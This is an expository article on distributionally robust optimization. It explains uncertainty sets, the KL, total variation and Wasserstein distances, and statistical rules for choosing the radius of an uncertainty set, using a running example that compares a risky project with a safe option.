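# Over-conservatism and competitive cost in agents that plan for the worst case

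## What does an agent do when it plans for the worst case over a set of models?

Worst-case planning, or robust decision-making, is a family of methods for choosing an action when nobody fully trusts the available model of the world. An ordinary planner estimates how likely each outcome is and picks the action with the best average result. A worst-case planner considers a set of models that might be true, works out each action's result under the model least favourable to that action, and picks the action whose worst result is best. Operations researchers use these methods for inventories and portfolios, control engineers use them to keep machines stable, and some AI safety researchers have proposed them for systems that must avoid catastrophic mistakes. The usual complaint is that they are over-conservative. An agent that guards against too much achieves a good deal less than it could have,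 and may lose out to agents that guard against less.

The *nominal model*, written $P_0$, is the single best estimate of the world, often just the record of past observations with equal weight on each. The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$ is the set of models the agent guards against (many papers write "ambiguity set"). It usually contains every model within some distance of the nominal one, and the *radius* $r$ fixes that distance. *Maximin* is the rule for choosing. If $f(x,\xi)$ is the payoff of action $x$ when the uncertain quantities turn out to be $\xi$, the agent solves

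$$\max_{x}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_P[f(x,\xi)],\qquad \mathcal U=\{P : D(P,P_0)\le r\},$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance between models. Much of the literature minimizes costs instead of maximizing payoffs, so the max and the min swap places. When the models are probability distributions, the method goes by the name of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). With $r=0$ the set contains only the nominal model and the agent behaves like an ordinary planner. A radius large enough to admit every distribution leaves the agent looking only at the single worst outcome each action could bring.

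One reason to plan for the worst case is the "optimizer's curse". A planner who compares many options and picks the one with the best estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too favorable. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) note in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that the chosen decision often disappoints on new data, even when those data come from the same distribution as the old. Guarding against models close to the estimated one counteracts this.

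According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), Allen Soyster proposed in 1973 to drop probabilities and guard equally against every parameter value in a set. That can be overly conservative in practice, and the survey gives this as the reason researchers turned to sets of distributions, an approach Herbert Scarf had pioneered in 1958. The survey also links this approach to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on an urn with an unknown mix, and maximin is an extreme form of that preference.

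### Measuring the distance between models

A radius means nothing until someone says how to measure distance. Three measures recur in the literature. The total variation distance is the largest disagreement between two models about the probability of any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P_0)=\sup_{A}\,|P(A)-P_0(A)|.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to what happens, when $P$ is the true one:

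$$\mathrm{KL}(P,P_0)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{P_0(z)}.$$

It is infinite as soon as $P$ allows something that $P_0$ rules out. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one model into the other:

$$W(P,P_0)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_\gamma[d(Z,Z_0)],$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all joint distributions in which $Z$ follows $P$ and $Z_0$ follows $P_0$. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and the cheapest plan for shovelling one into the shape of the other.

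These measures differ in which distributions they allow around a nominal model built from past observations. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a KL ball as a limit on how much an imagined adversary can re-weight the samples. The adversary can make bad past events more common but cannot invent new ones. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that such a ball can never contain a true distribution that is continuous, whatever the data. A Wasserstein ball can, because it allows probability mass to move to values that were never observed.

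### A project and a safe option

Suppose an agent can back a project that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1, or take a safe option that pays 2. The project's expected value is $9-2=7$, and an ordinary planner backs it. Now let the agent guard against the loss being more likely than the estimate, by up to $r$. The least favourable model puts probability $0.1+r$ on the loss, and the project's worst-case value is

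$$10(0.9-r)-20(0.1+r)=7-30r.$$

The project's worst-case value falls to 2 at $r=1/6$. The agent chooses the project when the radius is smaller than this, as the ordinary planner would, and the safe option when it is larger. If the nominal model was right, an agent that takes the safe option earns 2 when it could have earned 7.

With only two outcomes, $r$ here is the total variation distance. The agent makes the same switch at a KL radius of about 0.11, or at a Wasserstein radius of 5 if distance is in units of payoff, so the choice of measure changes only the scale of the radius. The choice matters more if the project could also lose 200, an outcome to which the nominal model gives probability zero. Under total variation, the adversary may shift $r$ of probability from winning 10 to losing 200. The worst-case value becomes $7-210r$, and the agent drops the project at $r=1/42$, a seventh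 of the earlier radius. Under KL nothing changes, since every model in the ball gives the new loss probability zero. Under Wasserstein the threshold stays at 5, because moving probability farther uses up proportionally more of the radius.

The word "robust" is an incomplete description of an agent unless the uncertainty set is also named. According to *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a decision built for one uncertainty set can even be less robust than the nominal decision when both are tested on a different set.

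The project involves a single choice, but many agents act repeatedly. The standard model for repeated choices is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for picking actions) that maximizes its return, the expected sum of rewards with later rewards discounted. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and it looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the simple example of a set containing all transition probabilities within $\epsilon$ of the estimated ones, where $\epsilon$ can vary with the number of times each move appears in the data. For general sets, even the worst-case return of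 a fixed policy can be intractable to compute, so researchers usually assume rectangularity, which lets the worst case vary independently from state to state.

An agent that plans for the worst case can still learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the agent does not know which is which. Without memory, its best policy is to toss a coin every round, which reaches the good state half the time. With memory, it can toss the coin once, see where it ends up, and reach the good state on every later round, whichever model is true, so its worst-case return is strictly higher.

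### What "too conservative" can mean

People who call a robust agent too conservative may mean different failings, and evidence of one is often not evidence of another.

Sometimes the complaint is about the agent's *certificate*, the performance level that its chosen decision is guaranteed to reach with a stated probability. At $r=0.15$ the project's certificate is 2.5. The agent backs the project anyway, and if the nominal model is right it earns 7. The certificate was then far too low, but this didn't reduce the agent's earnings, since the boldest planner would have made the same choice. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn identify a class of problems where this happens at every radius. One is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand. If the range of possible demand is unbounded, the worst-case cost rises in proportion to the radius while the best order stays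 the same.

Certificates can also be too pessimistic because the radius is larger than they need. Designers often choose the radius to secure *coverage*, the probability that the uncertainty set contains the true distribution, but a certificate can hold even when the true distribution is outside the set. At $r=0.2$, for example, the agent chooses the safe option, and its certificate of 2 holds even if the project would fail half the time, a failure rate well outside the set. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the smallest radius that makes the certificate reliable is never larger than the smallest radius that gives coverage at the same confidence. However, the smaller radius depends on the decision problem, so it does not carry over to other problems. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) reports that in robust optimization, too,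 the actual probability of protection is often higher than standard approximations indicate.

A more serious objection is that the decision itself does badly in the actual world. Whether this applies to the agent at $r=0.2$ depends on the true loss probability, which the agent does not know. If it is 0.1, the agent gives up 5. If it is 0.3, the project is worth only 1 and the safe option was the better choice.

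Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could measure true performance directly in a simulated market, because they had specified its return distribution. The market had ten assets, with riskier assets paying more on average. They gave the robust planner 30, 300 or 3,000 past observations, varied the Wasserstein radius, and averaged over 200 runs. True performance improved as the radius grew, up to a critical value, and then got worse. The reliability of the certificate rose sharply towards 1 near the same value. They saw this in every simulation but could not explain it theoretically. In this setting, a moderate radius corrected the optimizer's curse and left the investor better off than the nominal plan would have, and over-conservatism began only past the critical radius.

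Far past that point, the robust portfolio in that experiment drifts towards equal shares in all ten assets, whatever the observations were. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives a geographical example of the same effect, in which a firm must place a hub to serve customers whose future locations it does not know. At radius zero, the hub sits at the average location of the predicted customers. At a large enough radius, it sits at the centre of the whole region, even if nearly all the customers live in one corner.

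Planning for the worst case can also lead an agent to do nothing. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) studies the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. The project agent also stops acting once $r$ exceeds 7/30, or about 0.23, if its safe option is replaced with doing nothing for a payoff of 0. This counts as cautious only because the designer scored inaction as harmless, but a robot standing still in a moving crowd is in people's way. In optimization problems with hard constraints, the equivalent failure is a robust problem whose constraints no decision can satisfy.

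### Who sets the radius

A person has to choose $r$, and that choice determines how cautious the agent will be. The maximin calculation takes $r$ as an input and returns an answer for any value, sensible or not.

If the only concern is estimation error from a finite sample, statistical theorems can give a radius based on the sample size and a desired confidence level. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that these radii can depend on unknown features of the distribution and be overly conservative. It lists two alternatives, which are to tune the radius on held-out data or to treat it as a design parameter. A radius chosen by rule of thumb still protects against every distribution inside the ball, but without a known probability that the ball contains the true distribution.

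Statistics are less help in choosing the size of the set for some kinds of uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) observes that the appropriate radius in a robust MDP depends on whether the uncertainty comes from estimation error or from a mismatch between the model and the environment where the agent will operate. More data from the old environment reduces estimation error but does little to correct a mismatch with a new one. Predictions from modern machine learning pose a different problem. Kurtz and van Parys call them "wild" because they are usually accurate, but the tightest error bound anyone can prove is many times larger than the typical error. A set built on the provable bound is so large that the robust plan is practically useless, while a set built on the typical error comes with no guarantee.

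The radius is also hard to choose by intuition. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, write that a manager has no way to relate a KL radius of 0.01 to sales or returns. In the project example, that radius lets the loss probability rise from 0.1 to about 0.145, which lowers the worst-case value to roughly 5.7 but doesn't change the decision. If the safe option were worth 6, the same radius would reverse the decision.

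Since the radius is a choice, one can ask how much performance an agent loses at each radius, whether a better design could give the same protection with a smaller loss, and whether the choice would last. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (2017) reports that practitioners who find a robust solution too costly sometimes disregard it and use the nominal one, which amounts to setting the radius to zero. A firm selling a cautious agent could do the same, and would have a reason to if a rival's bolder agent earned 7 on average while its own earned 2.

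## How is the size of a KL or other divergence ball chosen?

Designers usually centre a divergence ball on the distribution of past observations, so choosing the radius means deciding how far the true distribution might be from the observed one. Statisticians have several methods for choosing it, which differ considerably in how much data an agent needs before it stops acting conservatively.

Take the project from the previous section, which pays 10 or loses 20, with a safe option worth 2. Suppose the loss rate of 0.1 comes from $n$ past attempts, of which one in ten failed. The project beats the safe option as long as the loss probability $p$ satisfies $10(1-p)-20p>2$, which means $p<8/30\approx 0.267$. A maximin agent therefore backs the project only when its ball leaves out every loss probability of 0.267 or more. The divergence between the observed rate and this break-even rate is

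$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0,P)=0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.267}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.733}\approx 0.086,$$

so the agent accepts the project once the radius falls below 0.086. Any rule that ties the radius to $n$ then gives a number of attempts after which the agent accepts.

The threshold in the previous section was 0.11 because the divergence there put the candidate distribution first, whereas here the observed distribution comes first. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, note that most earlier work put the candidate first. Putting the observed distribution first lets the ball include distributions that allow unseen outcomes, which is better for a finite record because it can easily miss a possible outcome. Suppose the designer knows that the project could lose 200, though no attempt has yet done so. With the observed distribution first, an adversary can make the project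 worse than the safe option by putting about 2% probability on that loss, and the agent accepts the project only when the radius is below 0.023.

### Confidence regions from the chi-square limit

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, build the uncertainty set as a confidence region for the unknown probabilities. They rely on a classical limit theorem. If each observation can take $k$ values and the observations are independent, then for large $n$ the quantity $2n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0,P^*)$, where $P^*$ is the true distribution, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of $k-1$ squared standard normal variables). A ball of radius

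$$r=\frac{\chi^2_{k-1,\,0.95}}{2n}$$

therefore has coverage of about 95%, where the numerator is the value that the chi-square variable stays below 95% of the time. The project has two outcomes, so the numerator is 3.84 and the radius is $1.92/n$. It drops below 0.086 at $n=23$. (Twenty-three attempts can't include 2.3 failures, but the calculation treats the observed rate as exactly one in ten.)

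The same method works for other divergences. A $\phi$-divergence is the average of $\phi(P/P_0)$ under $P_0$, for some convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$. Examples include KL and the chi-square distance, which has $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$. For a smooth $\phi$, the radius is the one above times the second derivative $\phi''(1)$.

The weakness of this rule is that it depends on $k$. Suppose someone sorts the same attempts into 20 categories, by weather or by supplier, although the payoff still depends only on whether the project failed. The break-even divergence remains 0.086, because the adversary's lowest-divergence plan is to scale up all the failing categories in the same proportion. But the chi-square value for 19 degrees of freedom is 30.1, so the agent now needs 175 attempts instead of 23, even though it has learned nothing new about the risk. The extra 152 attempts are needed only to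 cover details that don't affect the decision.

A simulation in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows the same excess. A newsvendor has ordered 30 units, and the task is to bound the expected loss from 30 observations of demand. Lam divided demand into 5 to 20 possible values and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The interval between the best and worst cases over the ball was meant to contain the true expected loss 95% of the time, but it did so in 99.6% of runs with 5 values and in effectively all runs with 10 or more.

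The rule also assumes that the analyst has the right list of outcomes or the right family of distributions. Ma and colleagues think that assuming the right family is too strong for real financial data, and warn that a wrong guess about the nominal distribution can make the confidence level meaningless.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The chi-square rule is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many attempts, so it may be inaccurate with 23. For a guarantee at every sample size, a designer can use a concentration inequality, which bounds the chance that the observed frequencies are far from the true probabilities.

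For two outcomes, the Chernoff bound does this in a few lines. Let $K$ be the number of failures in $n$ attempts, $p$ the true failure probability and $a<p$. For any $t>0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(K\le an)\le e^{tan}\,\mathbb E[e^{-tK}]=\left[e^{ta}(1-p+pe^{-t})\right]^n .$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $e^{-t}=\frac{a(1-p)}{p(1-a)}$, and it then equals $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(a,p)}$, where $\mathrm{KL}(a,p)$ is the divergence between failure rates $a$ and $p$. So the chance that the record looks too good by a divergence of more than $r$ is at most $e^{-nr}$. Including records that look too bad doubles the bound to $2e^{-nr}$, which equals 0.05 when $r=\log(40)/n\approx 3.69/n$. The agent then needs 43 attempts, or 35 if the designer is concerned only about records that look too good.

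For any finite number $d$ of outcomes, Van Parys and colleagues use a more general argument known as the method of types. Every possible table of observed frequencies at a divergence of more than $r$ from the truth has probability at most $e^{-nr}$, and there are at most $(n+1)^d$ such tables. The chance of seeing any of them is therefore at most

$$(n+1)^d e^{-nr}.$$

With $d=2$ and a 5% limit, the agent needs 152 attempts. Part of this requirement comes from overcounting, because the bound allows for $(n+1)^2$ different tables when two outcomes can produce only $n+1$. Using $n+1$ lowers the requirement to 87.

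| Rule at 95% confidence | Radius after $n$ attempts | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, two outcomes | $1.92/n$ | 23 |
| Chernoff, both directions | $3.69/n$ | 43 |
| Method of types, exact count of tables | $(3.00+\log(n+1))/n$ | 87 |
| Method of types, general bound | $(3.00+2\log(n+1))/n$ | 152 |
| Chi-square, twenty categories | $15.07/n$ | 175 |

The first four rows describe the same project, record, confidence level and shape of ball, so the gap between 23 and 152 comes entirely from the method of proof. An exact binomial calculation shows that thirty attempts with three failures are enough. If the true loss rate were 0.267, three or fewer failures in thirty attempts would have probability 0.024, just inside the 2.5% that a two-sided 95% test allows in each direction. The chi-square rule therefore sets the requirement a little too low, the Chernoff bound sets it somewhat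 too high, and the general bound sets it at five times the data needed. Even at 10,000 attempts, the general radius is still nearly six times the Chernoff radius, although both are tiny by then.

### The small-radius formula

How much does a given radius lower the value of an action? When the ball is small there is a simple answer. Write a candidate distribution as $P=(1+\delta)P_0$, where $\delta$ is the proportional change in the probability of each outcome and averages zero under $P_0$. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

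$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0,P)=-\mathbb E_{P_0}[\log(1+\delta)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{P_0}[\delta^2],$$

and $\mathrm{KL}(P,P_0)$ has the same expansion, so the order of the arguments stops mattering. A radius of $r$ thus limits $\mathbb E_{P_0}[\delta^2]$ to about $2r$. Let the payoff $f$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ under the nominal model. Moving from $P_0$ to $P$ changes the expected payoff by $\mathbb E_{P_0}[\delta(f-\mu)]$, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality can't be lower than $-\sqrt{\mathbb E_{P_0}[\delta^2]}\,\sigma$. The adversary reaches this limit by raising each outcome's probability in proportion to how far its payoff falls short of the mean. Hence

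$$\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_P[f]\approx\mu-\sqrt{2r\sigma^2}.$$

For another smooth divergence, the $2r$ becomes $2r/\phi''(1)$. Ma and colleagues derive the formula in this general form and conclude that the radius controls the decision-maker's attitude to risk. In their example of a portfolio manager, a radius of 0.01 can amount to requiring the probability of returns below −13% to be at most 2%.

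With the two-outcome chi-square radius, $1.92/n$, the worst case is $\mu-1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, the lower end of the textbook 95% confidence interval for a mean. The factor $\phi''(1)$ cancels, so every smooth divergence calibrated this way gives the same margin to first order. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, give a computational reason to use the ball instead of subtracting the margin directly. Subtracting a standard deviation can turn an easy optimization problem into a hard one, while the robust version stays easy and gives nearly the same answer.

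The project's payoff has a standard deviation of 9, so the formula gives a worst-case value of $7-9\sqrt{2r}$ at radius $r$. At a radius of 0.01 this is 5.7, and the exact value is 5.6. At 0.086 the formula gives 3.3, but the exact value is 2. The approximation is poor at the larger radius because the project's losses are rare and large, and an adversary can do more harm with such losses than one would predict from the variance alone. An agent that relied on the formula would accept the project after only 13 attempts.

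### Calibrating the certificate instead of the set

The textbook interval does not depend on $k$, which suggests that the chi-square rule with $k-1$ degrees of freedom gives more protection than necessary. Lam's explanation is that the degrees of freedom count the quantities being estimated, and someone evaluating a fixed decision is estimating only its expected payoff. The underlying theory is empirical likelihood, which Art Owen introduced in 1988. It ranks re-weightings of the observed data by how probable they make the data, and measures how far the weights must shift before the mean reaches a given value. Owen proved that when this value is the true mean, the shift, suitably scaled, follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

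So the designer can use $r=1.92/n$ regardless of how many values the data can take. With this radius, the agent with the meticulous clerk is back to 23 attempts. In Lam's newsvendor simulation, changing only the radius brought the success rate from nearly 100% to within about one percentage point of the intended 95%.

The smaller ball usually does not contain the true distribution, but its certificate is still right about 95% of the time. The resulting intervals are asymmetric, as Kuhn and colleagues note, which suits skewed problems. With three failures in 30 attempts, the empirical-likelihood interval for the project's loss rate runs from 0.026 to 0.239. The ordinary symmetric interval runs from −0.007 to 0.207, so it includes impossible negative rates and its upper limit is too optimistic.

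Owen's theorem applies to a decision fixed in advance, but an optimizer uses the data to pick whichever decision looks best. Lam therefore enlarges the ball until the bound holds for all decisions at once. This replaces 3.84 with the 95% quantile of the largest value in a family of correlated chi-square variables, one for each possible decision. The designer can estimate this quantile from the data. It is only slightly above 3.84 if chance affects all the decisions in much the same way, and larger if it affects them differently.

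Duchi and colleagues instead bound the value of the best possible decision. They prove that one degree of freedom is enough for this if the best decision is unique. A designer who needs only a one-sided bound can replace 3.84 with 2.71, which for the project means 16 attempts. This guarantees only that the best available decision is worth at least as much as the certificate in 95% of cases. The decision the agent picks may be worth less, and in a small sample the difference can matter.

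If each observation depends on earlier ones, the radius must also be multiplied by the ratio of the long-run variance to the ordinary variance. If failures come in runs that double the long-run variance, the 23 attempts become 45.

These are all large-sample results, and simulations by Duchi and colleagues show how large the sample may have to be. They ran each experiment 1,250 times with intervals that should have contained the true optimal value 95% of the time. For a portfolio of 20 assets, the intervals contained it in 75% of runs with 20 observations and 91% with 100. For a newsvendor with several products, the figures were 30% and 78%, while the ordinary normal interval succeeded in 91% of runs with only 20 observations. The intervals did worst on a problem about extreme losses with a heavy-tailed distribution, where re-weighted data cannot represent a loss larger than any in the sample.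 Their success rate there was 29% with 20 observations and 67% with 10,000, and it reached 94% only with 100,000.

### The least conservative certificate

Van Parys and colleagues derived the KL ball instead of assuming it. They considered every continuous rule that takes the observed frequencies and returns a certificate for each decision, and they defined a disappointment as a true expected payoff below the certificate. If the certificate is just the sample average, disappointment occurs about half the time, however large the sample. They therefore required the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, whatever the true distribution. The only rule that gives the highest certificates under this requirement is maximin over the KL ball of radius $r$, with the observed distribution as the first argument of the divergence.

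The proof has two parts. First, if the true distribution lies inside the ball, the worst case over the ball can't exceed the true value, so disappointment requires a record at a divergence of more than $r$ from the truth. Sanov's theorem, a basic result about rare events, shows that the probability of such records shrinks at rate $r$ or faster. Second, suppose another rule gives a higher certificate on even one possible record. Then some distribution strictly inside the ball around that record has a true value below that certificate. If that distribution were the true one, the probability of records like this one would shrink more slowly than $e^{-rn}$, and the rule's certificate would exceed the true value each time one occurred, so the rule would violate the requirement.

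This result means that no other construction can raise the certificate anywhere without weakening the protection. It also covers the certificate of whichever decision the agent chooses, so a separate correction like Lam's is unnecessary. But it assumes a finite list of outcomes and independent observations, and "least conservative" refers to certificates, not to what the agent earns. The requirement also constrains only the exponent, so a rule that disappoints with probability $1000\,e^{-rn}$ counts as just as safe as one that disappoints with probability $e^{-rn}$.

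The radius $r$ stays fixed as data accumulate, which is odd for practical use. If the designer sets $r=0.1$, the agent never accepts the project, even after a million attempts with a loss rate of one in ten, because $r$ remains above the threshold of 0.086. With $r=0.05$, it accepts after ten attempts with one failure, even though the Chernoff bound then only limits the chance of disappointment to 61%. A designer can let $r$ fall as $n$ grows so that the certificate approaches the true value, but then the probability of disappointment no longer shrinks exponentially. If $r$ is proportional to $1/n$, as under the chi-square rule, that probability settles near a chosen level such as 5%.

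### Models that the data could not rule out

Economists have also studied how to choose the radius. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) propose that an investor who suspects the available model of the economy is wrong should guard only against models that would be hard to tell from the nominal one with the data at hand. They wanted to know how much of the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk could plausibly come from this suspicion. They needed to limit the suspicion because fear of every conceivable model could explain any price.

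The measure of difficulty is the *detection-error probability*. Imagine a statistician who knows that either $P_0$ or a rival model $P$ generated the record, considers the two equally likely, and picks the one that makes the record more probable. The detection-error probability is the chance that this statistician picks wrongly. It is one half when the models are identical and falls towards zero as data accumulate. For independent observations it satisfies

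$$\text{error}\le\tfrac12\Big(\sum_z\sqrt{P_0(z)P(z)}\Big)^n,$$

a simple case of the bound that Anderson and colleagues prove for processes in continuous time. For models close together, the right-hand side is about $\tfrac12 e^{-nr/4}$, with $r$ the KL divergence between them. A fixed error level therefore makes the radius proportional to $1/n$, just as the chi-square rule does. In their set-up the designer adjusts a robustness parameter, computes the worst-case model that results, and checks how easily the data would expose it.

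Whether the agent accepts the project depends on whether the designer guards against the break-even model, which has a loss probability of 0.267. The exact detection error for this model is about 11% after 30 attempts and about 8% after 40. If the designer guards against every model with an error above 10%, the agent declines the project at 30 attempts and accepts it at 40. Using the bound instead of the exact error would delay acceptance until 66 attempts, so here too a loose bound makes the agent more cautious.

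This criterion is easier to explain than a bare radius, since people have some intuition for whether a careful statistician could mistake one model for another. It also addresses a different concern from the chi-square rule, which assumes the data are a fair sample and allows for sampling error. Anderson and colleagues consider an agent whose model may be wrong in ways that random shocks hide. Gathering enough data to settle the question would take so long that the agent, who discounts the future, treats the doubt as permanent and doesn't try to resolve it by learning.

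The 10% cut-off is still a convention, and it can admit very pessimistic models. Suppose the designer again allows for a loss of 200 that has never occurred. A model in which this loss has a 3% probability, and which otherwise matches the record, lowers the project's value to about 0.8. After 30 attempts without such a loss, the detection error is still 20%. This is above the cut-off, so the model belongs in the set, and the agent takes the safe option.

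## How is the size of a Wasserstein ball chosen?

A Wasserstein ball is a natural choice when the worst outcome may not have happened yet. A KL ball also allows new outcomes if the observed distribution is the first argument of the divergence, but moving 1% of the probability to a loss of 21 uses up as much of the radius as moving it to a loss of two million. The worst case is therefore unbounded if losses are. A Wasserstein ball keeps the worst case finite because moving probability farther uses up more of the radius.

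The agent backs the project once the Wasserstein radius is below 5 units of payoff. How soon that happens depends on how fast the designer shrinks the radius as attempts accumulate.

### Covering the true distribution

A designer who wants coverage needs a bound on the distance between the observed distribution and the true one. In one dimension this distance is the area between their cumulative curves. After $n$ attempts, the vertical gap between the curves is at most $\sqrt{\log(40)/(2n)}$ at every point with 95% probability, by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. The project's payoffs span 30 units, so the area is then at most 30 times this, or about $40.7/\sqrt n$. This bound falls below 5 at 67 attempts, compared with 43 attempts for the Chernoff rule and a KL ball.

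Under this rule, an agent that allows for outcomes that have never occurred needs many more attempts. If the project could also lose 200, the payoffs span 210 units and the agent needs 3,254 attempts, even if every loss so far has been 20.

Most decisions depend on several unknown quantities, and then the radius shrinks more slowly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a concentration bound that Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin proved in 2015. It applies to independent observations of $d$ quantities whose extreme values are rarer than under an exponential distribution. For $d$ above 2 and a radius of at most 1, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* gives it as

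$$\Pr\big(W(P^*,P_0)\ge r\big)\le c_1e^{-c_2nr^d}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

$$r=\left(\frac{\log(20c_1)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

Halving this radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ also depend on how heavy the tails of the true distribution are, which the designer doesn't know.

A better proof could improve the constants but not the exponent. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The region within a distance $\epsilon$ of at least one observation has a volume of at most $nv_d\epsilon^d$, where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Choose $\epsilon$ so that this equals one half. Then at least half of the probability lies farther than $\epsilon$ from every observation, and therefore

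$$W(P^*,P_0)\ge\tfrac12\,(2nv_d)^{-1/d}.$$

In ten dimensions, a ball built from 1,000 observations needs a radius of at least 0.21 to contain the true distribution, and one built from a million needs a radius of at least 0.11.

Such a ball is much larger than most decisions require. For an investment that pays the simple average of the ten quantities, the ordinary 95% margin of error for the expected payoff is about 0.006 with 1,000 observations. In a ball of radius 0.21, the adversary can lower all ten quantities by 0.067 at once, so the certificate drops by about twelve times the margin of error.

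### Asking for less than coverage

Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy proposed a weaker requirement, known as robust Wasserstein profile inference. As the review by Blanchet and colleagues explains, the ball need not contain the true distribution. It only has to contain some distribution that leads to the same best decision. If $\theta(P)$ is the best decision when $P$ is true, the designer picks the smallest radius for which

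$$\Pr\big(\theta(P)=\theta(P^*)\ \text{for some }P\in\mathcal U\big)\ge 0.95.$$

The simplest case is estimating a mean, where $\theta(P)$ is the mean of $P$. Shifting every observation by the same amount gives a distribution with the true mean that is as close as possible to the observed one. The Wasserstein distance between them is the distance between the observed mean and the true one. The designer therefore needs only the 95% quantile of the error in the mean, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. For the ten-dimensional cube, the radius is about 0.039 with 1,000 observations and 0.0012 with a million. In other problems, the designer replaces the mean with the condition that no small change to the decision improves its expected payoff.

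With 1,000 observations, the deduction for the investment falls from at least 0.067 to 0.012. The deduction is still twice the ordinary margin of error for a single investment because the certificate holds simultaneously for every weighting of the ten quantities.

This rule relies on a large-sample approximation, as Owen's method does for KL balls. It gives a radius of $1.96\times9/\sqrt n$ for the project's average payoff, so the agent accepts after 13 attempts. This is too soon, because if the true loss probability were at the break-even level of 0.267, 13 attempts would include at most one failure about 10% of the time, and the rule is meant to allow only 2.5%.

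A radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ also has a lasting cost. Blanchet and colleagues report that the robust estimate then has the same large-sample variance as the ordinary one, plus a bias as large as the sampling error itself. They accept this as a valid criticism for anyone who cares only about mean squared error, and reply that other criteria matter too, such as fairness to minority groups. (Some papers measure the cost of moving probability by squared distance and report a radius proportional to $1/n$. This is the same rate, since their radius is a squared distance.)

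Researchers are still extending profile inference to harder problems. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to an investor who trades continuously without knowing the assets' average returns.

Rui Gao's generalization bounds also avoid the slow rate. An agent needs only the expected payoff of each decision it might take, not the whole distribution, and sample averages converge at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. A designer can therefore look for a radius at which the certificates of all decisions hold at once. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026) prove a bound of this kind for quantile regression, which predicts the level that an outcome will stay below with a chosen probability. Their radius is a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, apart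 from a logarithmic factor.

However, the constant includes the term $360\sqrt{d+2}$, so with 30 predictors it exceeds 2,000, and the radius is above 20 even with 10,000 observations. In their simulation with normally distributed data, Zhang and colleagues searched only radii up to 2. The theorem's rate is useful, but a designer who used its constant to set the radius would get a model that almost ignores the predictors.

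### The radius as a penalty in regression

A radius that large makes a regression ignore its predictors because, in many regression problems, the radius acts as a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose a shop predicts daily sales from temperature and wants a small average absolute error. If an adversary may change the recorded temperatures by half a degree on average, a forecast with a slope of 3 sales per degree can get worse by up to 1.5 sales, and one with a slope of 2 by only 1. In general, when the adversary can move the predictors $x$ but not the outcome $y$,

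$$\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_P|y-\theta^\top x|=\mathbb E_{P_0}|y-\theta^\top x|+r\|\theta\|_*,$$

where $\|\theta\|_*$ measures the size of the coefficients. The right-hand side is ordinary regularized regression, in which statisticians add a penalty for large coefficients to avoid overfitting, and $r$ is the weight of the penalty. If the designer measures a move by the largest change in any one predictor, $\|\theta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. This is the penalty in the LASSO, a popular method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

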